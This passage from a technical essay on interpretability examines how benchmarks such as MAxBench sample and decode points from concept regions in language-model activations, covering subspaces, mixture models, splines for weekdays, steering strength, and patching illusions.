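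Combination sampling also spreads its points unevenly. The decoder directions have length one but need not be at right angles to each other. The expected squared norm is still kσ², because it depends only on the lengths of the directions, but the angles between them affect how far samples spread in each direction. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so that they point in fairly similar directions, samples spread twice as far along the direction the features share as along the direction that separates them. If the features stand for birds and fish, the samples vary more in what birds and fish have in common than in what distinguishes them.

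### Fitting the spread to the data

A single σ spreads samples equally along every basis direction, although real activations usually vary more along some directions than others. For example, animal activations might have a standard deviation of 40 along the first direction of a PCA subspace and 5 along the second. With σ = 20, the samples would miss many of the activations at the far ends of the first direction, and most would land where activations are rare along the second. PCA already computes the variance along each direction, so an evaluator could give each weight its own standard deviation. Training a probe doesn't produce these variances, but anyone with the activations can calculate them by projecting onto the probe's basis. A single σ is simpler, and it avoids giving the most weight to variation that happens to be common in the training sentences.

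MFA estimates the spread as part of the model. Within component c, an activation has the form

x = μ_c + W_c·z + ε

where μ_c is the centre, z comes from N(0, I), and ε is noise with a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. The covariance of the activations in the component is then W_cW_cᵀ + Ψ. The columns of W_c can have different lengths, and a long column means that activations vary a lot in that direction. To sample from the fitted cloud, an evaluator can draw z with a standard deviation of 1 and compute μ_c + W_c·z, with no σ to tune. Rotating the columns among themselves changes neither the covariance nor the distribution of the samples, so it does not matter that the individual columns have no fixed meaning.

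MAxBench does not use this option. After selecting a component, Appapogu and colleagues sample it the same way as the other subspaces. If they first convert W_c into directions of length one, as their definition of an affine subspace requires, they discard the fitted spread. The benchmark's MFA scores are therefore better read as a test of one component's location and directions than of the full mixture. The same conversion would also discard the spread that factor analysis fits.

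The original MFA experiments give some support for sampling around a centre. *From Directions to Regions* trained twelve mixtures on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations for each mixture. The mixtures had between 1,000 and 32,000 components, with ten directions in each component. One component covered film and television genres. Moving an activation towards its centre made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Adding one of the component's directions favoured "fantasy" and "adventure", and adding another favoured "detective" and "spy". Completeness requires this behaviour, in which the centre holds the general concept and the directions select particular values, but the researchers chose this example for illustration.

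In their systematic steering test, they blended the model's activation with a component's centre at 15 strengths, generated eight completions at each, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the results for concept and fluency. Centres beat sparse autoencoder features in most settings. Their median score was roughly double that of the features on Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher on Llama-3.1-8B, apart from one layer where the centres did less well. ReFT-r1 and prompting did better than the centres. The test used only centres, not random points drawn from the components, so it supports the centres but not the fitted spread.

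Another of their experiments shows that the spread can hold information that the centre lacks. They intervened on parts of an activation and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. For facts about a city's continent, country and language, using only the centres worked about as well as using the whole mixture. But for a variable that tracks the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, removing the directions reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%. ANIMALS may resemble either case. If different animals have different centres, one component will miss most of them. If they share a centre, the directions have to distinguish them.

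Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, also sample from a fitted Gaussian, which they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace, but they fit it to probe weights instead of activations. For each of sixteen concepts, such as birds, they had GPT-4o write 5,000 examples with the concept and 5,000 without it. Because a probe's direction changes with its training data, they trained 1,000 probes per concept, each on a random sample of 1,000 examples with the concept and 1,000 without it. They then calculated the mean and variance of each coordinate across the 1,000 probe directions, treated the coordinates as independent, and drew new directions within one standard deviation of the mean.

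In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical draw from such a Gaussian is about √4096 = 64 standard deviations from the mean, even though each coordinate is usually within one or two. The limit of one standard deviation presumably applies to each coordinate separately, because if it applied to the total distance, the samples would be almost identical to the mean.

Zhao and colleagues tested the sampled directions on two Llama 2 chat models and Gemma-7B. They checked whether the samples resembled the trained directions and classified new examples as accurately, and whether related concepts had similar directions. They also steered models towards joyful film reviews. They report that the sampled directions did better than a single probe or a difference in means while keeping the text fluent, although in the abstract they claim only a potential to balance steering with fluency.

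Their approach avoids the sign problem because the samples cluster around a mean direction that already points towards the concept. But the spread of the samples measures how uncertain the probe's direction is, whereas the spread of a cloud of activations reflects how much one bird differs from another. Training each probe on four times as many examples would roughly halve the variation in the directions, although the birds would be as varied as before. The samples are closer to repeated estimates of "bird" in general than to a range from eagles to penguins. The steering test cannot show whether they would produce such a range anyway, since its goal was only to add joy to the reviews, not to produce many different values of a concept.

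## How are points drawn from a curved manifold?

To draw a point from a curve, an evaluator picks a random position along it and computes the activation at that position. The curve has a finite length, so the evaluator doesn't need to tune σ as they would for a flat region. But they have to know the order of the concept's values and normally need activations for all of them. Appapogu and colleagues therefore limit their main test of curves to the days of the week.

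### Why straight lines fail on a circle

Suppose that the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. Monday and Thursday are then 154.3 degrees apart, and there are two ways to find a point halfway between them:

- Averaging the two activations gives the midpoint of the chord, the straight line from Monday to Thursday. This point is only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, the nearest days, and 1.22 from Saturday, the furthest. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so the midpoint is not really near any day.
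- Going half of the way around gives the midpoint of the arc. This point is on the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each.

A straight line between nearby points stays closer to the manifold. The midpoint of the chord from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, so it almost reaches the circle.

Sampling from a flat region has the same problem. In the plane that contains the circle, the previous section's rule would spread samples around the centre with a standard deviation of σ. If samples between 0.8 and 1.2 from the centre count as close to the circle, the best σ is 0.70, and even then only 29% of samples qualify. About 48% are too close to the centre and 23% are too far out. A larger σ leaves fewer samples near the centre but puts more outside the circle.

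These figures describe only the geometry, not what the model writes from the middle of the circle.

### Fitting a spline

A spline is a smooth curve that consists of polynomial pieces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fit splines to several ordered concepts, and MAxBench uses their code. The procedure has five steps:

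1. Compute the centroid of each value.
2. Use PCA to project the centroids into fewer dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues use up to 64.
3. Give each centroid a position along the curve. For K values, the positions can simply be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to K − 1.
4. Join each centroid to the next with a cubic polynomial in each dimension. Choose the polynomials so that their first and second derivatives match wherever two pieces meet.
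5. If the concept is cyclic, add a piece from the last centroid back to the first, and match the derivatives there too.

For the days of the week, these conditions leave only one possible curve. Its seven cubic pieces have 28 coefficients in each dimension. Passing through the right centroid at both ends of each piece gives 14 conditions, matching the first derivatives where pieces meet gives seven more, and matching the second derivatives gives the last seven. An open curve is two conditions short because its ends don't join, so Wurgaft and colleagues set the second derivative to zero at each end.

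The spline can be very close to a circle even though the procedure doesn't assume one. If the centroids are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the spline is 0.998 from the centre halfway between two adjacent days.

The spline passes exactly through every centroid, so any error in a centroid also bends the curve. The weekday task that Wurgaft and colleagues use has 49 prompts, seven for each day, so each centroid averages only seven activations. Projecting the activations into 64 dimensions would not remove any noise, because 49 activations can vary in at most 48 directions.

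For cyclic concepts such as days and months, Wurgaft and colleagues take each centroid's position from its angle in the plane of the first two principal components, so the order comes from the activations. For letters and ages, they supply the order themselves.

### Drawing a position

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. The evaluator draws a number s uniformly between 0 and 7 and splits it into a whole part and a fraction:

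s = k + t, with k a whole number and 0 ≤ t < 1

The whole part k selects the piece of the curve that starts at centroid k, and t sets how far along that piece the point lies. For example, s = 2.5 gives a point between Wednesday and Thursday, and s = 6.25 gives one on the piece from Sunday back to Monday. The evaluator computes the spline at s and reverses the PCA projection to get a full activation. If the model switches from one day to the next near the middle of each piece, each day gets about a seventh of the samples.

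An open curve through K values has only K − 1 pieces, because no piece joins the last value to the first. Appapogu and colleagues give the range of s as 0 to K for all curves. On an open curve, one draw in K would fall beyond the end, so the range should stop at K − 1. This does not affect their results for days, where the curve is closed.

Even with the right range, the first and last values of an open curve get fewer samples, because each has a piece on only one side. The letters from C to Z have 23 pieces between them. If the model switches letters halfway along each piece, C and Z each get about 2.2% of the samples and every other letter gets about 4.3%. A completeness score would count this as slightly uneven coverage, even if the representation is fine.

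Drawing s uniformly also gives every piece the same share of the samples, whatever its length. The benchmark's list of years has a gap of 89 years between 1687 and 1776, but a gap of only four between 1861 and 1865. A curve through these years would give both gaps the same number of samples, so each year in the shorter gap would get about 22 times as many as each year in the longer one, assuming the model passes through the years in each gap at a steady rate.

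Whether this is a fault depends on what we want to cover. Equal shares are reasonable if the goal is to cover the listed years evenly. If the goal is to cover the curve itself evenly, the evaluator can draw by length instead. The length of the curve up to γ(s), the point at position s, is

ℓ(s) = ∫₀ˢ ‖γ′(u)‖ du

The evaluator draws a length uniformly between zero and the curve's total length, then finds the value of s at which the curve reaches that length. Wurgaft and colleagues already measure lengths along their curves by dividing each path into 150 short steps and adding up the distances, so a sampler could use the same calculation.

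### What happens when a day is missing

Appapogu and colleagues also fit splines with some days withheld. These splines did worse than those fitted to all seven days, and the numbering of the remaining days can explain some of the worse performance.

Suppose Wednesday is missing from the evenly spaced circle and the evaluator renumbers the other six days from 0 to 5. A single piece of the curve then runs from Tuesday to Thursday. Halfway along it, where Wednesday should be, the curve is only 0.76 from the centre, so it passes inside the circle. Roughly the middle half of this piece belongs to Wednesday, so Wednesday gets about 8% of the samples instead of 14%.

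Leaving a gap in the numbering works better. If Tuesday stays at 1 and Thursday stays at 3, the spline is 0.95 from the centre at Wednesday's position, and Wednesday gets its full seventh of the samples. But the evaluator has to know that a day is missing and where it belongs, which is easy for days but harder for a concept that nobody has listed in full. A missing first or last value on an open curve is worse, because the curve ends before reaching that value.

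Even a curve that covers every value of a concept can miss most of the variation within each value. Real activations for Wednesday scatter around Wednesday's centroid, but every sample lies exactly on the curve. The samples also tend to be shorter than real activations, because the average squared length of a set of activations equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance around it.

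### Do models follow the curve?

A good fit does not show that the model uses the curve, so researchers have tested this by changing activations. As Appapogu and colleagues describe the experiment, Engels and colleagues replaced one day's angle on the circle of days with another's, rebuilt the activation, and found that the model's predictions changed. This swap tests the positions of the days, but a sampler also uses the points between them.

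Wurgaft and colleagues tested these intermediate points in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, along with similar questions about months, letters and ages, and recorded the residual stream at layer 28. For pairs of values such as Tuesday and Friday, they then moved the activation from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, along either the spline or a straight line. They did this for up to 50 pairs and averaged the model's output probabilities over 16 prompts.

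Along the spline, probability moved steadily from each value to its neighbour. Along the straight line, it often jumped between non-neighbouring values, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to the concept had more combined probability than any single value.

To measure the difference, they fitted a second curve through the model's normal output distributions, one average distribution for each value. At each step, they compared the steered output p with the nearest distribution q on this curve, using the distance

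−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero if p and q are identical. The table gives the total over the 50 steps.

| Task | Prompts | Total along the spline | Total along the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line's total is on average 2.8 times as large, but both totals are small for weekdays. If a normal output puts nearly all its probability on one day, an even split between Monday and Thursday is about 0.35 from the nearest normal output. A total of 0.93 therefore equals fewer than three such steps out of 50. For most of the straight path, the model presumably still puts nearly all its probability on a single day, and its output is abnormal only during the switch from one day to another.

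Teleportation is a serious fault when moving a model smoothly from Monday to Thursday. But the sampling test draws each point separately, so a point that decodes to Thursday is a valid sample even if a neighbouring point decodes to Monday. Exclusivity suffers only where unrelated tokens take over. This may be why affine subspaces do about as well as splines on the days of the week. The larger totals for ages suggest that curvature could matter more for concepts with many closely spaced values, but the benchmark has not tested splines on such concepts.

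Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced different amounts of the activation on the two paths, which could explain some of the difference in results. On the spline path, they replaced only the part inside the PCA subspace and kept the rest from the prompt. On the straight path, they replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages. The jumps are probably due to the shape of the path, since it is hard to see why replacing more would make the model skip Tuesday and Wednesday. The factor of 2.8 is less certain, and a straight line inside the same subspace would be a fairer comparison.

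### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that the distance between two values along the activation curve correlated strongly with their distance along the output curve, with r = 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly, with r = 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters, and 0.36 for ages.

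The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look because, for letters and ages, the researchers drew both curves through the values in the same order. Distance along either curve therefore grows as the values get further apart in that order. If the segments between neighboring values have similar lengths, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the centroids are in random places. Straight-line distances don't depend on the order, so their correlations aren't inflated in this way.

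A reverse experiment avoids some of this problem. The researchers started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search began from a straight line and could bend it in 32 dimensions. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation spline, with an R² of 1 for a perfect match:

| Task | R² of the optimised path | R² of the straight line |
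|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search did not reward the path for staying near the activation spline, yet the path bent towards it. This is fairly good evidence that the spline reflects how the model produces its answers. The match is clearly weaker for ages, even though ages had one of the highest correlations in the distance test.

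The same paper shows what points off the curve look like when decoded, using a small network trained to predict the next video frame of a car driving in a valley. The network's encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, which trace a folded curve as the car's position changes. Frames decoded from points along the curve showed the car moving smoothly up the hill, while those decoded from a straight line between two points on the curve showed a blurred car or one whose location was ambiguous.

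### Changing a distribution that the model has inferred

It is not obvious what the model should output at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) chose a task where intermediate points have a correct answer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number came close to that distribution.

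The researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. The corresponding activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 gave a second curve, at right angles to the first.

Linear probes gave further signs of curvature. A probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 also worked for nearby pairs of means, but its accuracy fell for pairs further from 300 and 350. If one direction encoded the mean everywhere, the probe should work across the whole range.

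They then took activations for a mean of 300 and tried to move the model's prediction to a mean of 500. One method followed the straight line between the centroids for 300 and 700, and the other followed a spline through the intermediate centroids. When the straight path brought the mean to 500, the predicted distribution was much too wide. The spline kept the distribution closer to the target.

A flat region could therefore fail in a way that the benchmark would not detect. In this experiment, changing the mean wrongly changes the spread too, but every output is still a number, so a judge that only checks for numbers would give both methods full marks.

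It is less clear that the wide distributions are unnatural. In another experiment, the same researchers switched the source of the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through the prompt. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model also produces wide distributions without steering when its evidence is mixed. The straight path may leave the curve for one standard deviation and enter a region that the model uses for a different standard deviation.

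Wurgaft and colleagues found something similar for days of the week. They asked Llama-3.1-70B weekday questions and grouped them by how many days the model had to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed a ring, and together the rings formed a surface like a bent cylinder. Moving around one of the first three rings still took the model through the days in order, but the model was less certain of its answers on the rings for larger sums. A single curve through the averages would miss this second dimension, so it might cover all seven days but leave out much of the region where the model represents them.

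### Replacing the order with a metric

A spline needs a labelled centroid for each value and an order in which to connect them. Riemannian geometry offers a possible way to do without both. A Riemannian metric is a rule for measuring the length of a small step, and the rule can change from place to place. If G(h) is the metric at activation h, a small step v has length

√(vᵀ G(h) v)

Ordinary distance is the case where G is the identity matrix everywhere. We could instead measure a step by how much it changes the model's output. Let F(h) be the output distribution that activation h produces, and let J be the matrix of F's derivatives. Wurgaft and colleagues write this metric as

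G(h) = Jᵀ g J + εI

where g measures distance between output distributions and ε is a small positive constant. A step that barely affects the output is then very short, and a step that changes the answer from Monday to Tuesday is long. A researcher could calculate or learn such a metric from the model's outputs, without giving the days numbers from 0 to 6.

However, distances between outputs are not enough to produce the right order. If any output distribution is allowed, the shortest path from certainty about Monday to certainty about Thursday is a direct mixture of the two, which skips Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by staying on the curve of outputs the model normally produces, but they fit that curve through labelled centroids. A version without labels would have to learn which mixtures are normal from unlabelled activations or outputs.

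A metric also only measures steps, so a sampler would need several more things, the first being a region to stay inside. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but probabilities for seven days and one "other" category have only seven independent values. At any point, a small step in at least 4,089 independent directions leaves these probabilities almost unchanged. The metric doesn't limit movement in those directions, so the sampler could drift far from any real activation.

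The sampler also needs a probability for each part of the region. This is simple on a known curve, where drawing positions with probability proportional to the length of γ′(s) under the output metric gives equal numbers of samples to equal changes in output. Parts of the curve where nearby values produce clearly different outputs would then get more samples than parts where the outputs are similar.

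In a larger region, sampling evenly by volume can go badly wrong. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a second metric, based on how common activations are:

G(h) = (α·e^(−E(h)) + β)⁻¹ I

Here e^(−E(h)) is high where activations are common, and α and β are positive constants. Steps are longer where activations are rare, so the shortest paths avoid those regions. Volumes are also larger there. In 64 dimensions, halving the quantity in brackets multiplies the local volume by 2³², or about four billion. A sampler that spread its points evenly by volume would put nearly all of them where real activations are rarest, but we want them where activations are common.

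In a better sampler, the density of activations would determine where to move and the metric would determine how far. For example, the sampler could start from a real activation, propose small random steps, and usually reject steps into rare regions. The evaluator would have to check that this process can reach every other day from Monday. If it got stuck near Monday, the completeness score would be low because of the sampler, not the representation.

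### What sparse autoencoders recover of a curve

A sparse autoencoder can only add features with non-negative weights, so it needs several to represent a circle. Suppose a dictionary has one direction for each of the seven days, all pointing outwards from the centre of the circle. The point on the circle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday equals 0.555 times the sum of the Tuesday and Wednesday directions. If only one feature may be active, the best approximation misses the point by 0.43.

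The seven features together reproduce every point on the circle, but the dictionary does not record that they belong together or which combinations of weights keep a point on the circle. Four directions, two for each axis of the plane, would represent the same circle just as accurately, so the number of features need not match the number of days.

As a result, neither of MAxBench's two ways of sampling autoencoder features follows the circle, even though the features describe it perfectly. Independent sampling gives points on seven lines that cross at the centre, and combination sampling spreads points over the whole plane. Restoring the curve would require another step, such as recording the combinations of feature strengths that real sentences about days produce and sampling from those.

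Choosing the right features is also difficult. The circle of days lies away from the origin, so a dictionary might have one general feature for days of the week and others for position on the circle. Because the benchmark's selection favours broad features, at low ranks it could select the general feature and leave out most of those that distinguish Monday from Thursday. These possibilities follow from the geometry and the sampling rules, and real dictionaries may divide a curve less neatly.

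### Why animals have no spline

Thirty animals have no natural order. There are about 4 × 10³⁰ ways to arrange them in a closed loop, compared with 360 for seven days, and each arrangement gives a different spline through the same centroids. Appapogu and colleagues consider extending the method to such concepts non-trivial and leave it to future work.

Sarfati and colleagues found that probes for neighbouring means resemble each other, and that they could estimate a missing probe from those on either side. They would not expect this from probes for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, because no meaningful scale connects these categories.

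An arbitrary order threatens completeness more than exclusivity. A curve from lions to newts might pass through the middle of the animal region, where the model could still write about some animal, so exclusivity might hold. But a curve through 25 animals won't necessarily pass near the other five, and if the evaluator has withheld all the fish, it might never come close to one. This is less of a problem for a curve of days, because the neighbours of a missing day show where it should be.

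More dimensions would help only if the values have known coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues placed words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B long random walks on it, so that the model could learn which words were neighbours. They then fitted a two-dimensional surface to the words. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted row but left the column mostly unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. The researchers knew every word's grid position, but for animals someone would have to choose coordinates such as size or habitat, and the results would depend on that choice.

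The evaluator could also mix the centroids directly, by drawing thirty non-negative weights that add up to 1 and taking the weighted average of the thirty animal centroids. This does not require the centroids to be ordered, and the samples always stay in the region between them. However, if all sets of weights are equally likely, the largest weight averages only about 0.13, so nearly every sample would be a blend of many animals close to the overall mean. Favouring uneven weights would move the samples towards individual animals, but the evaluator would then have to tune how uneven to make them, much like tuning σ for a flat region.

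## How is a sampled point decoded?

A sampled point is a list of numbers, so a network has to turn it into something readable. Appapogu and colleagues use the model under study for this. While the model answers an ordinary instruction, they mix the point into its activation at one layer, and the remaining layers turn the mixture into words. The response therefore depends on the point, but also on the prompt, the mixing strength, and how the model handles activations it may never produce by itself.

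### Mixing the point in or adding it

Let h be the activation the model has just computed for the current token, and s the sampled point. The researchers replace h with

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

where α is the strength. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 1 only the sample remains at that token, although later attention blocks can still bring in information from earlier tokens. The more common way to steer with a single direction is h′ = h + αs, which keeps all of h.

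In the earlier two-dimensional example, mammals lie around (−2, 3), birds around (0, 3) and fish around (2, 3), and other subjects lie near height 0. Suppose the model is partway through a sentence about tax law, with h = (4, 0), and the evaluator has drawn the mammal point s = (−2, 3).

| α | Mixing: (1 − α)h + αs | Adding: h + αs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (2.5, 0.75) | (3.5, 0.75) |
| 0.5 | (1, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
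| 0.75 | (−0.5, 2.25) | (2.5, 2.25) |
| 1 | (−2, 3) | (2, 3) |

At full strength, mixing reaches the mammals, while adding reaches the fish because the 4 from the tax sentence remains. Adding a bird point would give (4, 3), which is beyond all the animals. Mixing suits the test better because the aim is to find out what s decodes to, regardless of the sentence's original position.

Appapogu and colleagues give a practical reason. They note that adding often works well for methods that return one direction, but in their experiments it greatly reduced the diversity of the outputs, which frequently collapsed to a few entities from the concept. They report no figures for this and don't explain it.

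One possible cause is that these models rescale each activation to a standard length before a block processes it, so the block's output depends mainly on the activation's direction. For the same h and α, two samples are equally far apart under either formula, but adding usually produces longer activations, so rescaling leaves added samples closer together than mixed ones. If h and s have equal lengths and are at right angles, then at α = 0.5 the mixture is 0.71 times as long as h and the sum is 1.12 times as long. After rescaling, two such samples are about 1.6 times as far apart with mixing as with adding.

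The shortening also has a disadvantage, because h′ could be shorter than any real activation. The rule for choosing σ keeps the length of s within the range of real activations, but the later layers receive h′. If h and s both have length 100 and are at right angles, an equal mixture has length about 71. The loss is smaller if h and s point in similar directions. Rotating h towards s, instead of moving it in a straight line, would avoid the shortening.

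### Neutral prompts and a fixed layer

The AlpacaEval prompts don't ask for the concept, because a prompt about zoos would produce text about animals whatever point was sampled. Appapogu and colleagues tune their settings on five prompts and test on five others, so that the settings aren't fitted to the test prompts.

A prompt can be neutral for one concept but less so for another. For example, the judge counts "road" and "street" as vehicle terms and "annual" as a reference to years, and an answer about restaurants might well contain such words even without steering. Running the test prompts without steering would show how often this happens, but the results tables don't include that baseline.

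The researchers intervene at the layer where they recorded the activations, because the same direction can have a different effect at another layer. They use layer 17 in Gemma-3-1B, 53 in Gemma-3-27B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 27 in Qwen-3.5-4B. They chose middle-to-late layers because the meaning of the text is well formed there and earlier work had successfully steered models at such depths. They also needed layers with a publicly released sparse autoencoder.

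The depth of the intervention determines how many layers remain to process the sample and fit an animal into the sentence. Fewer than ten of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers remain, compared with about a dozen of Llama-3.1-8B's 32. Differences between models may therefore partly reflect the choice of layer, and the researchers list the use of a single layer as a limitation.

### Strength and decay

The recorded activations come from the token just before an animal's name. Steering the model strongly with such an activation pushes it to write a name immediately, even mid-phrase, and doing this at every token could make it write "lion" over and over. This seems to have been a problem in practice, because the judge's instructions give zero for fluency to outputs that string together three or more disconnected animals, countries or other entities.

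Appapogu and colleagues deal with it in two ways. First, they try a grid of values for α and keep the one that gives the best steering performance. If α is too small, the sample has no visible effect, and if it is too large, the text falls apart. Second, they reduce α exponentially as the model writes, which can be expressed as

αₜ = α₀e^(−λt)

where t is the number of tokens written so far. The paper gives neither the values of α nor the rate of decay. If α started at 0.6 and halved every five tokens, it would be 0.3 after five tokens, 0.15 after ten and about 0.04 after twenty. The model would then finish its answer almost unsteered, which protects fluency and keeps the answer on the instruction. If it has already written "lion", that word stays in the context and the rest of the sentence can build on it.

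Decay makes later words weaker evidence about the sample. A response that starts with lions may go on to zebras because the model has learned that the two live together, even if the recovered region contains nothing about zebras.

The chosen strength also determines which point the test evaluates. At α = 0.3, with h and s of equal length and at right angles, h′ is still about 67 degrees away from s. The test would then evaluate points between ordinary text and the recovered region, so a low score could mean that the region is wrong or that the steering is too weak.

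As a simple control, the evaluator could record a real activation from just before the word "lion", mix it in with the same strength and decay, and count how often the response mentions a lion. If real lion activations lead to a mention of a lion only half of the time, a sampled point is unlikely to do better.

### Reading the next-token probabilities

The evaluator can also decode a point without having the model generate text. They insert the point at one token, run the remaining layers once, and read the probability of every possible next token. Wurgaft and colleagues decoded the points on their curve of weekdays this way.

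The probabilities show alternatives that a written response can leave out. For example, "lion" might have a probability of 60% and "tiger" 30% at one point, but a single response would probably mention only one of them. This method needs no judge or decay.

But it covers only one token, so it misses an animal that would have appeared later in the sentence. Names that span several tokens are also ambiguous. When Appapogu and colleagues checked whether models could predict the right country, they accepted "United" as the start of "United States", though it could also begin "United Kingdom". A relative increase in probability can also exaggerate an effect. If a point raises the probability of "newt" a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model will still almost never write the word.

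### Asking a model to describe the point

Another option is to ask a language model what an activation represents. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, inserts the activation into a second prompt designed to draw out its content. For example, the prompt can repeat several words in turn, such as "cat" followed by "cat", and end with a placeholder for the activation, so that the natural continuation is a word for whatever the activation represents. Activation oracles, from 2025, are language models fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them.

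These methods can reveal information that the model would not mention when answering a neutral instruction. But a language model tends to answer whether or not the activation contains the answer. If the evaluator asks which animal a point represents, the model may name a plausible animal even if the point represents none. Asking the same question about random points of the same length would show how often this happens.

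An oracle trained on activations from real text may be unreliable on a sampled point that no text produces. Even a correct description doesn't establish what the model under study would write when steered with that point, which is what the steering test measures. For example, the oracle might detect newts in a point that would never lead the model to write about newts.

### Decoding into images

Vision models turn an image into a vector but usually cannot turn the vector back into an image. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, used a separate diffusion model for this, a type of image generator that produces an image to match a given vector. They trained their own for faces and satellite images, which took about three and a half days on four A100 processors, and used a public one for microscope images of tissue.

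They started from real images rather than random points. For each image, they moved its vector up and down along a concept direction and decoded both results, which gave a pair of images that should differ only in the concept. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, then wrote a short description of the concept. To grade the description, GPT-4.1 used it to predict which held-out images contained the concept. The table shows the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Guessing would score 50%. The columns for faces are labeled with the model that wrote the descriptions. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions for tissue and satellite images.

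| Images shown for contrast | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 52.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random real images without the concept | 65.9% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Decoded images | 67.2% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Decoded images did better than random real images only for faces, and only when GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions. That gain of 1.3 points is small but larger than the 0.6 points the researchers estimated they could reliably detect. For tissue and satellite images, showing decoded images gave worse results than showing no contrast images.

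Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of concept. Glasses and hats are local additions that a generator can remove without changing the face. "Open water" can fill an entire satellite image, so it is unclear what the image should look like without it. ANIMALS might be in between, since an evaluator could remove a lion from a picture but could not say which animal, if any, belongs in its place.

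An image generator also has to fill in every pixel, including details that the vector doesn't specify, so some visible differences between two images may come from the generator. In the video experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, points off the curve decoded to a blurred or ambiguous car, which was a useful sign that something was wrong. A diffusion model trained to produce realistic images might hide the problem by generating a sharp car from the same kind of point.

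The generator is also separate from the vision model, so its images show what another network can reconstruct from the vector. Steering a language model avoids this problem because the model under study decodes the point with its own layers.

### Can the model respond through a pathway it does not normally use?

Even when the model does its own decoding, it may produce the right output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. To patch along a direction v of length one, from input A into input B, researchers compute

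h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The patch can change the output to what A would have produced even if the model doesn't store the relevant information along v. This can happen when v combines two unrelated directions. Activations differ between the two inputs along the first, disconnected direction, but this difference doesn't affect later computation. Along the second, dormant direction, activations stay constant on real inputs but would affect the output if they changed. The patch takes the difference along the disconnected direction and adds part of it along the dormant one, which changes the output.

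Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the patch had replaced the signal, but the third unit still holds 1.

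They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives the milk to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how it does so and found no significant role for the feed-forward block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction inside that block that pushed the model towards "John". They measured how often each patch flipped the model's answer and how far it moved the log-odds between the two names, as a percentage of the shift that would make the names equally likely on average.

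| Part patched | Shift in log-odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect in the feed-forward block depended on a part of the direction that the block does not pass on to the rest of the model. Copying the whole block had almost no effect and slightly favoured the correct name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect did not require anything the block had learned.

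The direction in the residual stream did much better. The researchers suggest this is because every update to a token passes through its residual stream, so no earlier component can carry the same information around the patch. No direction in the residual stream is unreadable to all later components, so they approximated the test of disconnection by removing the part of the direction that three attention heads known to matter for the task could not read.

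### The reply and what remains of the objection

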